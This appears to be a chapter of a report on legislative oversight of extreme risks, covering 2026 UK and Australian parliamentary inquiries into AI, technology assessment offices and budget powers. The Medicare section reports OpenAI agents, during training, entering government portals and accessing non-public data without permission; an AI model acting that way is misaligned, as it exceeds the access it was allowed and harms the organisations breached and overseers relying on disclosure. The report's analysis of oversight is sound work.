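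The committee's notice of the 13 October hearing, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), lists three panels in one afternoon. Four AI researchers, including former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, came first, followed by representatives of the four companies and then officials. This order let members put the researchers' criticisms to the companies within the hour, then ask officials whether anyone could enforce the companies' assurances.

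The next day the committee announced an inquiry with no end date. It said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would issue separate calls for evidence on specific questions, track its recommendations and return to anything left unanswered.

Committees can also question ministers by letter, which takes very little effort. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, sent the AI minister a list of questions about the Hugging Face attack, which the committee published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether companies had to report such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. She also asked how ministers would protect the independence of ARIA, a public research funder, now that its chair had taken a role at Anthropic. She gave the minister two weeks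 to reply and told him she intended to publish his answer, so any evasion would be public.

### Witnesses who stay away

Most Commons committees can order people to appear and hand over documents, and anyone who refuses may be in contempt of parliament. The penalties are largely theoretical, as the Commons last fined someone in 1666. In 2019 it admonished Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, for refusing to give evidence about false news. That July he became the prime minister's chief adviser. The US Congress can ask prosecutors to charge people who ignore its orders, and in 2024 Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser, spent four months in prison for doing so. But the prosecutors work for the executive and can decline to bring charges.

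These powers do not reach people abroad. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee, even when it met jointly with legislators from eight other countries. The committee did obtain internal Facebook documents from an American businessman who had copies from a lawsuit, because he was visiting London at the time. Foreign companies usually send a witness because refusing looks bad, but they choose who it is.

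Secrecy is another obstacle, because intelligence agencies tell ordinary committees little. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sees classified material, but the prime minister must clear its reports, and Boris Johnson did not clear one on Russia until after the 2019 election. During the AI hearing in October 2026, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, warned in a speech nearby that AI might transform biological weapons, although it had not yet done so. The committee holding the hearing could cite his speech but not the intelligence behind it.

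AI companies also keep secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told MPs that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Committees rely heavily on former employees to learn about such work, because they can hardly demand documents they do not know exist.

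### Preparing for extreme risks

One British inquiry examined extreme risks in general, before Parliament was discussing frontier AI. In October 2020, during the pandemic, the House of Lords appointed a committee to study how the government assesses and plans for national disasters. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative, chaired it, and its members included Martin Rees, an astronomer who has written widely about threats to humanity. The committee heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions and received 99 written submissions, according to CSIC, a Cambridge research centre whose founding head also sat on the committee.

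British officials ranked dangers by likelihood and impact in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. They told the committee that other governments considered it a gold standard. They had put a pandemic in the highest category, but they had influenza in mind. Arbuthnot opened a Lords debate on the subject in January 2023 and recalled the official advice that a coronavirus might cause up to 100 deaths. He said 211,000 people had died by then (Parallel Parliament (2023)).

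Officials had thus identified roughly the right danger but were wrong about its size by a factor of about 2,000. The committee called the system "deficient and too inflexible", according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, and criticised it as centralised and opaque. Secrecy probably made the mistake harder to find, because scientists outside government were not allowed to see the figures and so could not check them.

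*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, mainly recommended that forecasts of separate disasters no longer be relied on and that general resilience be built instead. General resilience is the ability to cope with many kinds of shock, including unpredicted ones. The report also proposed a chief risk officer to head a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience.

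General resilience makes sense for floods, power cuts and most epidemics, since trained volunteers and spare hospital beds help with all of them. It offers much less protection against extreme risks, which a government has to prevent and therefore forecast.

In March 2022, ministers replied in the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) that they agreed with "the spirit" of the report, and they adopted several of its ideas. A Resilience Framework published that December created a head of resilience, a less powerful post than the one the committee had wanted, and promised Parliament an annual statement. Officials began assessing accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two, and published a more detailed public version of the risk assessment. The government did not set up the independent-looking office the committee had proposed. The changes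 were not all due to the committee, because ministers had already promised a resilience strategy in March 2021, and the pandemic did more to persuade them than any report.

The committee could not press ministers on the rest, because it ceased to exist when it published its report. The House debated the report thirteen months later. The Commons business committee has kept its AI inquiry open, so it can still press ministers as long as its members stay interested.

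### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, one of its agents entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, by email to a publicly listed address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach later that month, and OpenAI's representative apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The company maintained that no personal health records were involved.

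The joint select committee on AI has twelve members from Labor, the Liberals and the independents. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declined to appear before it and sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, instead.

Albanese had already made the basic facts public, so the hearing was most useful for what it revealed about the delay. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more before contacting anyone, and that it had not approached ministers because its staff treated the breach as a technical matter for technical people (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

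That admission should worry legislators more than the breach itself. The statistics were not sensitive, and Kwon called the method "not super-sophisticated". If a government cannot detect an unsophisticated intrusion, it depends on the company responsible to notice and disclose it. OpenAI agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, and that this had let it warn New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours.

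Dave Orr of Anthropic told the same hearing that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found nothing similar in Australia. The committee had no independent way to check his claim. Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites from AI agents.

The government set up a taskforce on the breaches, began reviewing its own computer security and considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. It was also considering a duty to report cyber incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed slow responses and anxiety in Canberra as well.

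### What MPs learned in London

At the London hearing a week later, Kokotajlo said that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high" and that he had felt pressure to soften his public statements. Another former OpenAI researcher, Steven Adler, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous", but conceded that the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024. Both men resigned before the events of 2026, and people who leave over safety are unlikely to be typical of the staff. Their evidence was still valuable because current employees risk their jobs, and sometimes their shares, if they speak.

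The companies disagreed in front of the committee. Representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that some safety rules should be compulsory, and the OpenAI representative suggested starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's representative preferred to talk about technical standards, and Meta's pointed to existing regulators of particular industries (Infobae). Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told a reporter that he had wanted to expose these differences and show that self-regulation could not be trusted. His choice of witnesses suited that aim, which matters when weighing the result.

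OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told MPs that the company was "not racing to the bottom", citing its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model he said "didn't refuse enough" (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). The example supports his claim that OpenAI is cautious, but it also confirms that OpenAI alone made the decision.

Duff Gordon and Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith promised to act if British intelligence or the AI Security Institute gave them convincing evidence that a model was dangerous. They added that they could not always switch a model off, because other companies also host the models on their own machines (TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*). The kill switch amendments would have to cover those hosts too.

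Henry de Zoete, who directs the AI Security Institute, acknowledged that it could not stop a company from releasing a model the institute considered dangerous. The institute does not certify or approve models. When asked, Cat Little, the top official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole system was voluntary for now.

In 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the 2023 summit (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). A month before the hearing, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had already pointed out that the institute had no statutory power. The hearing was important because the responsible official said so on the record, an hour after two of the companies had asked for binding rules. That made it harder for ministers to argue that regulation would drive the industry away.

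### Ten gaps and a new regulator

The committee published its report on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. Seven of its eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law and practice:

1. nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable
2. no public body can demand access to a model
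3. companies' safety claims need no independent verification
4. controls on training, containment and use inside the company are too weak
5. developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release
6. they do not have to report incidents
7. no authority can restrict or halt a model
8. safeguards are too weak for releases that cannot be reversed
9. liability is unclear, and injured people have too few ways to seek redress
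10. whistleblowers have too little protection

Much of this list comes from the autumn's events. OpenAI's late email to Australia illustrates the sixth gap, and De Zoete's answer illustrates the seventh. The eighth concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them and cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator would be able to order independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training or testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service with uncontrollable risks. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable and answer to Parliament for that decision, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would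 enforce the limits.

Keeping the regulator separate may help the institute keep its access to models, which currently depends on companies' cooperation. Companies may share less with an organisation that can also punish them. But a separate regulator would need its own technical staff, in a field where companies pay far more than governments do.

The bigger difficulty, as with Sobel's bill against superintelligence, is that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction, as the committee accepted. A regulator in London could keep a commercial service out of Britain, but it could do little about a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download. The committee therefore also asked ministers to publish objectives for international talks within three months, but insisted that the talks should not delay rules at home.

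It presented all this as good for business. It used OECD estimates to calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that people would adopt the technology only if they trusted it. The figure is the top of a wide range. The argument about trust is plausible, but the case for controlling an irreversible risk would be just as strong if that argument were wrong.

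### The human rights inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights worked more slowly and mainly studied harms that already occur. It opened its inquiry in July 2025, held ten hearings, received more than 70 written submissions and reported on 14 September 2026. By then a new prime minister had taken office, and the committee acknowledged that there had been many important developments since it finished taking evidence (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026)).

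Its examples included sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and facial recognition in public places without consent. At one hearing, members asked Microsoft and Meta who should be responsible when somebody is harmed after relying on a chatbot's false answer. Microsoft's witness thought responsibility should follow "meaningful control", and Meta's expected courts to look at several parties. Neither proposed a specific legal rule (Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*). The committee concluded that big developers were passing liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that liability should rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

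The committee recommended banning some uses of AI, such as subliminal manipulation, and requiring approval before anyone deploys a system with a high risk of violating human rights. A parliament could adapt that approval procedure for extreme risks, although the committee did not design it for them.

The committee's proposed single regulator would cover every industry. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, objected that one body might lack the specialist knowledge needed for fields as different as healthcare and law. The business committee's proposed regulator partly avoids this objection because it would concentrate on high-risk developers. But Parliament now has two proposals, and ministers who want neither could use the differences between them as a reason to wait.

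### Replies that commit to nothing

On 16 September Byrne wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied within a week. He confirmed that he had not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation, and enclosed a newspaper article he had written. He made no commitment, but said the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

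Governments can also fail to act on more definite replies. In January 2025 the government answered the science committee's 2024 report on AI. It agreed that Britain needed AI legislation, promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the most powerful models, and said it would put the AI safety institute, as it was then called, on a statutory footing (Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025)). Twenty-one months later the institute still depended on voluntary cooperation. After the October hearing, Byrne complained that officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act.

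Committees sometimes get part of what they want. In its reply to a Lords report on AI and copyright, the government confirmed that it no longer favoured letting developers train on copyrighted works whose owners had not opted out. But on transparency about training data, it offered only to develop "best practice", as the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* shows. Ministers had announced the change on opt-outs before they replied, so it is unclear how much the committee influenced it.

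The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November 2026. Three days later, Ludlam and her colleagues, writing for a law firm, still described it as expected. The reply to the business committee is due in January.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a partial answer sooner, when he appeared at the end of November before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the other committees. He told them that a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools", and that public bodies and others had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to seek an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wants independent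 experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, but at this stage he was asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with testing (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*), which does not close any of the ten gaps.

A committee can also run out of time, as happened in Canada. In February 2024 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, told the House of Commons industry committee that AI might surpass humans within two decades, or even within a few years. He urged members to pass the government's AI bill quickly, even if imperfect. The committee was still working through the text when the government ended the session in January 2025, which killed the bill.

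### Who advises the legislators

Few legislators are engineers, and many of the people most eager to explain AI to them work for AI companies or campaign groups. Some parliaments have therefore set up technology assessment offices, which study what a technology can do and how lawmakers could respond.

In 1972 the US Congress created the first parliamentary body for assessing technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, oversaw it. Its staff set out the options and their likely consequences but generally left the choice to Congress. They produced about 750 reports, some of them on extreme risks. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) described what attacks of different sizes would do to the United States and the Soviet Union. A 1993 report estimated that a small plane spreading 100 kilograms of anthrax over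 Washington on a calm, clear night could kill one to three million people.

By 1995 the OTA had 143 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year. Republicans had just won control of Congress after promising to cut spending, and they wanted to cut Congress's own budget first. Critics said that other agencies did similar work and that the OTA's reports, which often took well over a year, arrived too late to be useful. Some conservatives had also resented the office since the 1980s, when it published doubts about President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. Congress stopped the funding but never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive the office by funding it again. A House committee proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget did not include the money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has since taken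 on some of the work with a science team of more than 100 people.

The OTA's advice seems to have influenced some decisions, though nobody can tell how Congress would have voted without it. In 1983 the office found little scientific evidence for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. Former staff also credit the office with saving hundreds of millions of dollars on a government computer system. But the missile defence programme, where the stakes were highest, continued despite the OTA's doubts.

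Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is much smaller and has never had more than a few dozen staff. It started in 1989 on donations, and Parliament has funded it since 1993. It is best known for briefings of about four pages, which suit a member preparing for a debate next week, as the OTA's reports rarely did, but leave little room for original analysis. Germany's Bundestag pays a research institute in Karlsruhe roughly €2 million a year for longer studies. Denmark lost its public board of technology in 2011, when the state withdrew its funding for a small saving, as with the OTA. A private foundation took over the board's work.

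France has the clearest case of influence. Its parliamentary office for science and technology, created in 1983, consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators who write the reports themselves. In 1990, after protests had halted the search for a place to bury nuclear waste, the deputy Christian Bataille studied the problem for the office. Parliament based a law on his report in December 1991. The law required fifteen years of research on three ways of dealing with the waste before parliament made a decision, and in 2006 parliament chose deep burial as the main solution. Bataille had an advantage over staff advisers because he could vote, and he guided the bill through the National Assembly himself.

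These offices can summarise research on frontier AI, but they do not have the staff or computers to test the models. In Britain the AI Security Institute, which is part of the executive, tests them. In November its experts wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed that this was highly uncertain. MPs heard the warning because the prime minister chose to read it to them.

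## Budget powers over dangerous technologies

Public bodies that test or study dangerous technology, such as the AI Security Institute, depend on funding that a legislature has to approve. This control over public money, often called the power of the purse, lets legislators start or end a programme. The US Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by withdrawing its funding, without repealing the law that created it. The power has worked best on weapons that only a government would pay for, and is much weaker over frontier AI because private companies finance the technology.

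### Congress and the Commons

The US Constitution lets the Treasury pay out money only after Congress has appropriated it, meaning set it aside by law for a purpose. The president's budget is only a request, which the appropriations committees in each chamber rewrite line by line. They can set minimum and maximum amounts. A draft bill for 2027 from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would give a trade agency $590 million and reserve "not less than" $16.4 million of it for enforcing duties on unfairly priced Chinese goods. It would also let the agency buy cars for use abroad at up to $65,000 each. The committees also write instructions into explanatory statements. These are usually not legally binding, but agencies tend to follow them because the same members decide next year's budget.

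Many programmes need two laws. An authorisation act creates the programme and often suggests a sum, and an appropriations act supplies the money. Congress can therefore order an agency to do something and never pay for it.

The executive can also decline to spend what Congress provides, although a 1974 law limits this. In August 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to answer. The Supreme Court let him withhold most of the money.

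In Westminster systems, only ministers can propose spending. Each British department puts an estimate of its needs to the House of Commons, and members may vote to reduce or reject it, but not to increase it. They almost never reduce or reject one. The Commons last refused an item in 1919, when it voted against funding a second bathroom for the Lord Chancellor. A government that lost a vote on its main spending would probably have to resign or call an election, so its own members support it. In 1975 the Australian Senate held up the government's budget bills, and the governor-general dismissed the prime minister. Members are unlikely to risk a crisis like that to get another £20 million for a safety laboratory.

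### The nuclear bunker buster

A bunker buster burrows tens of feet into the ground before it explodes, which greatly increases the shock to anything buried there. The United States already had one nuclear bunker buster, the B61-11, when the Bush administration asked for money to study a more powerful one, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator. Congress provided the full $15 million requested for 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005), but halved the 2004 request to $7.5 million.

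The administration then asked for $27.6 million for 2005. Its projections for the following years brought the total to about $485 million, so critics doubted that officials wanted only a study. David Hobson, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds nuclear weapons, led the effort to remove the money, as Boese recounts in *Congress Cuts Nuclear Bunker Buster Again*. In June 2004 the Senate voted 55 to 42 against an amendment to delete the funds, but the final spending act contained nothing for the weapon, according to another Congressional Research Service report (2005).

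Hobson could prevail because a small group of negotiators from both chambers settles the final text, and members then vote on the whole package. President Bush could have vetoed the package, but only by rejecting the budgets of many departments over one study. This is an efficient way to stop a weapon but not a very democratic one, since most senators had voted to keep the money.

The administration asked for money again for 2006, requesting $8.5 million split between two departments. In the spring of 2005 the National Research Council had reported that such a weapon, used near a city, could kill more than a million people. That October Senator Pete Domenici announced that the agency in charge of warheads had dropped its request. The Congressional Research Service's *Bunker Busters* (2006) records that Congress gave the Pentagon $4 million to study a conventional penetrator instead, and that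 the warhead agency closed the nuclear project.

Refusing to fund the weapon was easy in some ways, because no factory was making it and the laboratories could not sell it to anyone else. The military still wanted to be able to destroy buried targets, and the United States later built a 30,000-pound conventional bomb for that purpose, dropping several on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A funding refusal also lasts only for the budget year, so opponents have to win again whenever an administration asks for the money.

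### Paying to secure Soviet weapons

Congress can also fund something the executive has not requested. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, some 30,000 nuclear weapons were spread across what became four countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, feared that some would be stolen or sold. An early plan for $1 billion in aid collapsed in November because members did not want to be seen helping Moscow during a recession at home.

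Nunn and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, revived the part that dealt with weapons by attaching it to a bill on a European arms treaty. The Senate approved their amendment by 86 votes to 8. It let the Pentagon use up to $400 million of its existing budget to help transport, store and destroy Soviet weapons. The president first had to certify that each recipient met conditions such as spending its own money on disarmament and not reusing the nuclear material in new warheads.

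The Bush administration had not asked for the programme and was lukewarm about it at first. Officials moved slowly, which they could do because the law permitted the spending without requiring it. Later administrations took more interest. By 2001 Congress was providing $300 million to $400 million a year, according to Woolf (2001). The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* describes later growth to more than $1 billion a year across three departments.

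By the programme's own count, it had deactivated about 7,600 strategic warheads by 2013, when Russia ended most of the cooperation. Workers had removed these warheads from their missiles but had not necessarily dismantled them. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. Treaties and diplomatic pressure contributed to these reductions, but the programme paid for much of the physical work when the former Soviet states had little money for it. Woolf noted that some members of Congress doubted whether every project served American security. For two years Congress blocked money for a plant to destroy Russian chemical weapons.

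### Riding on the defence bill

Nunn and Lugar attached their proposal to someone else's bill, as members often do when they cannot get debating time for their own. Members most often use the annual defence authorisation act, which covers military pay and policy. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, and a president cannot veto a single clause without vetoing the whole bill.

So many members add measures to the act that negotiators remove most of them. The House put several housing measures into its version of the act for 2023, for example, but negotiators kept only one, according to NLIHC, an American housing group.

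Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as a separate bill, which would have set up a committee drawn from several agencies. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*, the committee was to study risks able to "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale". The text reappeared in October 2022 as an amendment to the defence bill (Congressional Record, 2022) and became law in a reduced form on 23 December. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the disaster relief agency, coordinate the assessment of these risks.

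The act required a report to four congressional committees within a year, with expert estimates of the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years, according to the text published by FindLaw (2024). It also called for a plan for catastrophic incidents and an exercise to test that plan.

The two agencies delegated the assessment to a research centre run by the RAND Corporation, as Pielke describes in *Global Existential Risks*. RAND published it in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It covered asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. Members who want to act on any of these risks now have an official document to cite. But an authorisation act does not provide money, so members would have to vote again to fund work on reducing the risks. The law requires a new report only every ten years.

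### A deadline for finding asteroids

Congress has given NASA two targets for finding asteroids. In 1994 it asked for a plan to find, within ten years, at least 90% of the near-Earth objects a kilometre or more across, which are large enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. NASA has since found at least 90% of them, and none of those found is on course to hit Earth in the next century. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find, by 2020, 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, any one of which could devastate a region.

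NASA missed the second deadline. After 20 years it had found only 44% of the asteroids, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*. NASA estimates that there are about 25,000 in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Killer-Asteroid Search Hits Bump as Biden Team Urges NASA Delay* (2022), so about 14,000 still have not been found. Many are too dark for ordinary telescopes. In *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer*, Mainzer (2025) told Congress that nobody had yet deployed telescopes sensitive enough to find them while they were still far away. She leads NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for the asteroids' heat.

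The search was also short of money. In 2009, four years after the mandate, NASA was spending only about $4 million a year on it. By 2014 it was spending about ten times as much, but a space telescope costs far more. In June 2022 NASA moved $33 million of the $143 million that Congress had appropriated for NEO Surveyor that year to other projects, according to SpaceNews. It also cut its 2023 request for the telescope.

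Because of these savings, NASA had to replan the mission. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) found that the replan raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028. The team now hopes to launch in September 2027. Completing the 2005 mandate should take 10 to 12 years of operation, so NASA may reach the target in the late 2030s, nearly two decades late.

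Congress has become more generous in funding the telescope. A group of senators asked for at least $320 million for it in 2026 (Office of Senator Kelly, 2026). The White House requested $266.3 million and Congress provided $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. Congress could have increased funding much earlier. The 2005 law had no penalty for missing its deadline, and Congress kept approving budgets that made the target unreachable, perhaps because voters rarely reward spending on disasters that have not happened.

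### Who pays for AI testing

The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the national standards agency, NIST. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The explanatory statement for the appropriation, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, set a minimum for NIST's AI work ("no less than" $55 million) but a maximum for CAISI ("up to" $10 million).

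In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to give CAISI a basis in statute and authorise $20 million a year for it until 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that members put off deciding how much CAISI needs. Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know the exact amount. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

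Even if Obernolte's bill passes, appropriators would still have to fund it. The House spending bill for 2027 would cut NIST's research account by $119 million, to $725 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). It relied on a stopgap law that funds agencies until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. Agencies generally cannot expand under such a law, even when both parties want them to.

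More money would solve only part of CAISI's problem. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, and neither companies nor other agencies have to take its advice, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress could at least require CAISI to send those assessments to congressional committees as a condition of future funding.

According to Transformer in July, the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. A spending plan from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the institute £66 million for 2025–26, falling to £60 million a year until 2030. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, The Straits Times reports in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If ministers spread this evenly over the last three years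 of the plan, the institute would have £100 million a year.

The same Budget included £165 million for protection against AI-assisted biological threats (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026) and £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. It also gave a government unit that invests in British AI companies an extra £140 million (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026), which is more than the institute's increase.

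MPs did not set any of these figures. They vote on DSIT's overall estimate, which was more than £15 billion for 2026–27 (DSIT), and the institute's planned £60 million is about 0.4% of that. Parliament has less control over spending than Congress, yet the British institute has the larger budget. British ministers could increase it within weeks of a scare because they did not need anyone else's agreement first, whereas in Washington Obernolte has to persuade both chambers, their appropriators and the president. A later British government could cut the money just as quickly.

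### Conditions on AI money

Most of the conditions Congress has attached to AI spending are requests for information. The spending package of February 2026 gave the Treasury 270 days to report on how it uses AI against money laundering and how it could use more, according to Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026). A Senate proposal for 2027 deals more directly with danger and would give the Treasury 180 days to brief members on the risk that AI models will exploit unknown software flaws at banks, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026).

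The most far-reaching funding condition would have weakened regulation. The 2025 clause against state AI laws was part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the US Senate, and the rules for such bills exclude provisions without a real effect on the budget. Supporters therefore rewrote the clause so that states would have to suspend their AI rules to receive a share of $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

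Congress could also refuse to fund dangerous government uses of AI, much as it refused to fund the bunker buster. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to bar federal money for any autonomous system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. It did not pass. The defence act for 2025 contains a statement of policy on keeping humans in control of such decisions, which is weaker because it does not block spending.

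### When companies pay

Congress could stop the bunker buster because the laboratories had no other source of money, whereas AI companies raise money from investors and customers. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. CAISI's annual budget is equal to about seven minutes of that spending.

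The comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of those data centres serve ordinary customers and testing a model costs far less than building one. A public institute has to compete with the companies' salaries without having to match their overall spending. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested to Obernolte's committee that experts could join the government for limited periods.

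Legislators could make companies pay for their own supervision. The US Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its budget from fees on the industries it regulates. A similar levy on frontier AI developers could raise $100 million without much difficulty and make testers less dependent on annual appropriations. Because testers would then rely partly on the industry's money, a statute should fix the fee and prevent companies from negotiating it.

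Public money also gives legislators some influence over companies that want government contracts. The Trump administration has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Congress could require independent safety tests of any model that a company trains or runs on those machines. But the administration wants Congress to approve this money through the same simple-majority procedure that senators used for the 2025 budget bill. House appropriators called its wider plan to fund defence this way "risky and uncoordinated". If Congress agrees, members will lose the chance to revise the conditions on the money every year, and the procedure's rule against provisions without a budgetary effect could exclude a safety-test requirement.

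## How public concern and future generations are represented

Voters worry about some remote dangers and have several ways of telling parliament, though they rarely ask their representatives about asteroid telescopes or AI testing budgets. A few countries have also tried to give future generations a representative, since they may have the most to lose from an irreversible disaster.

### How a remote risk reaches a legislator

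Personal letters from constituents matter partly because the effort of writing them shows concern. Identical emails from a campaign website count for less, though a large number of them is hard to ignore. Petitions take even less effort, so parliaments usually require many signatures. In Britain, the government responds to a petition at 10,000 signatures and Parliament considers it for debate at 100,000, according to UK Parliament. A petition asking the government to help prevent a race to superintelligence had 63 signatures in June 2026.

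Campaign groups and experts can also ask to see members in person. These meetings suit unfamiliar risks because members can ask questions and raise objections, but they only represent people who can get a meeting. A good poll includes people who would never write to a politician, but it is a weak measure of how much they care, since answering takes only a few seconds.

### What polls on AI have found

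Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has repeatedly asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited, more concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 US adults were more concerned and 9% more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% the next summer, and has hardly moved since. The question is about daily life, so the answers cover worries about jobs and schoolwork as well as catastrophe.

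Most Americans also think AI is advancing too quickly. In February 2026, 63% said so in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, and only 2% said it was too slow. A later AP-NORC poll put the figure at 64% (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The two polls worded the question differently, but they suggest that the summer's attacks by AI agents did little to change the public's view of the pace. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast", and people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, as Labow (2026) also reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

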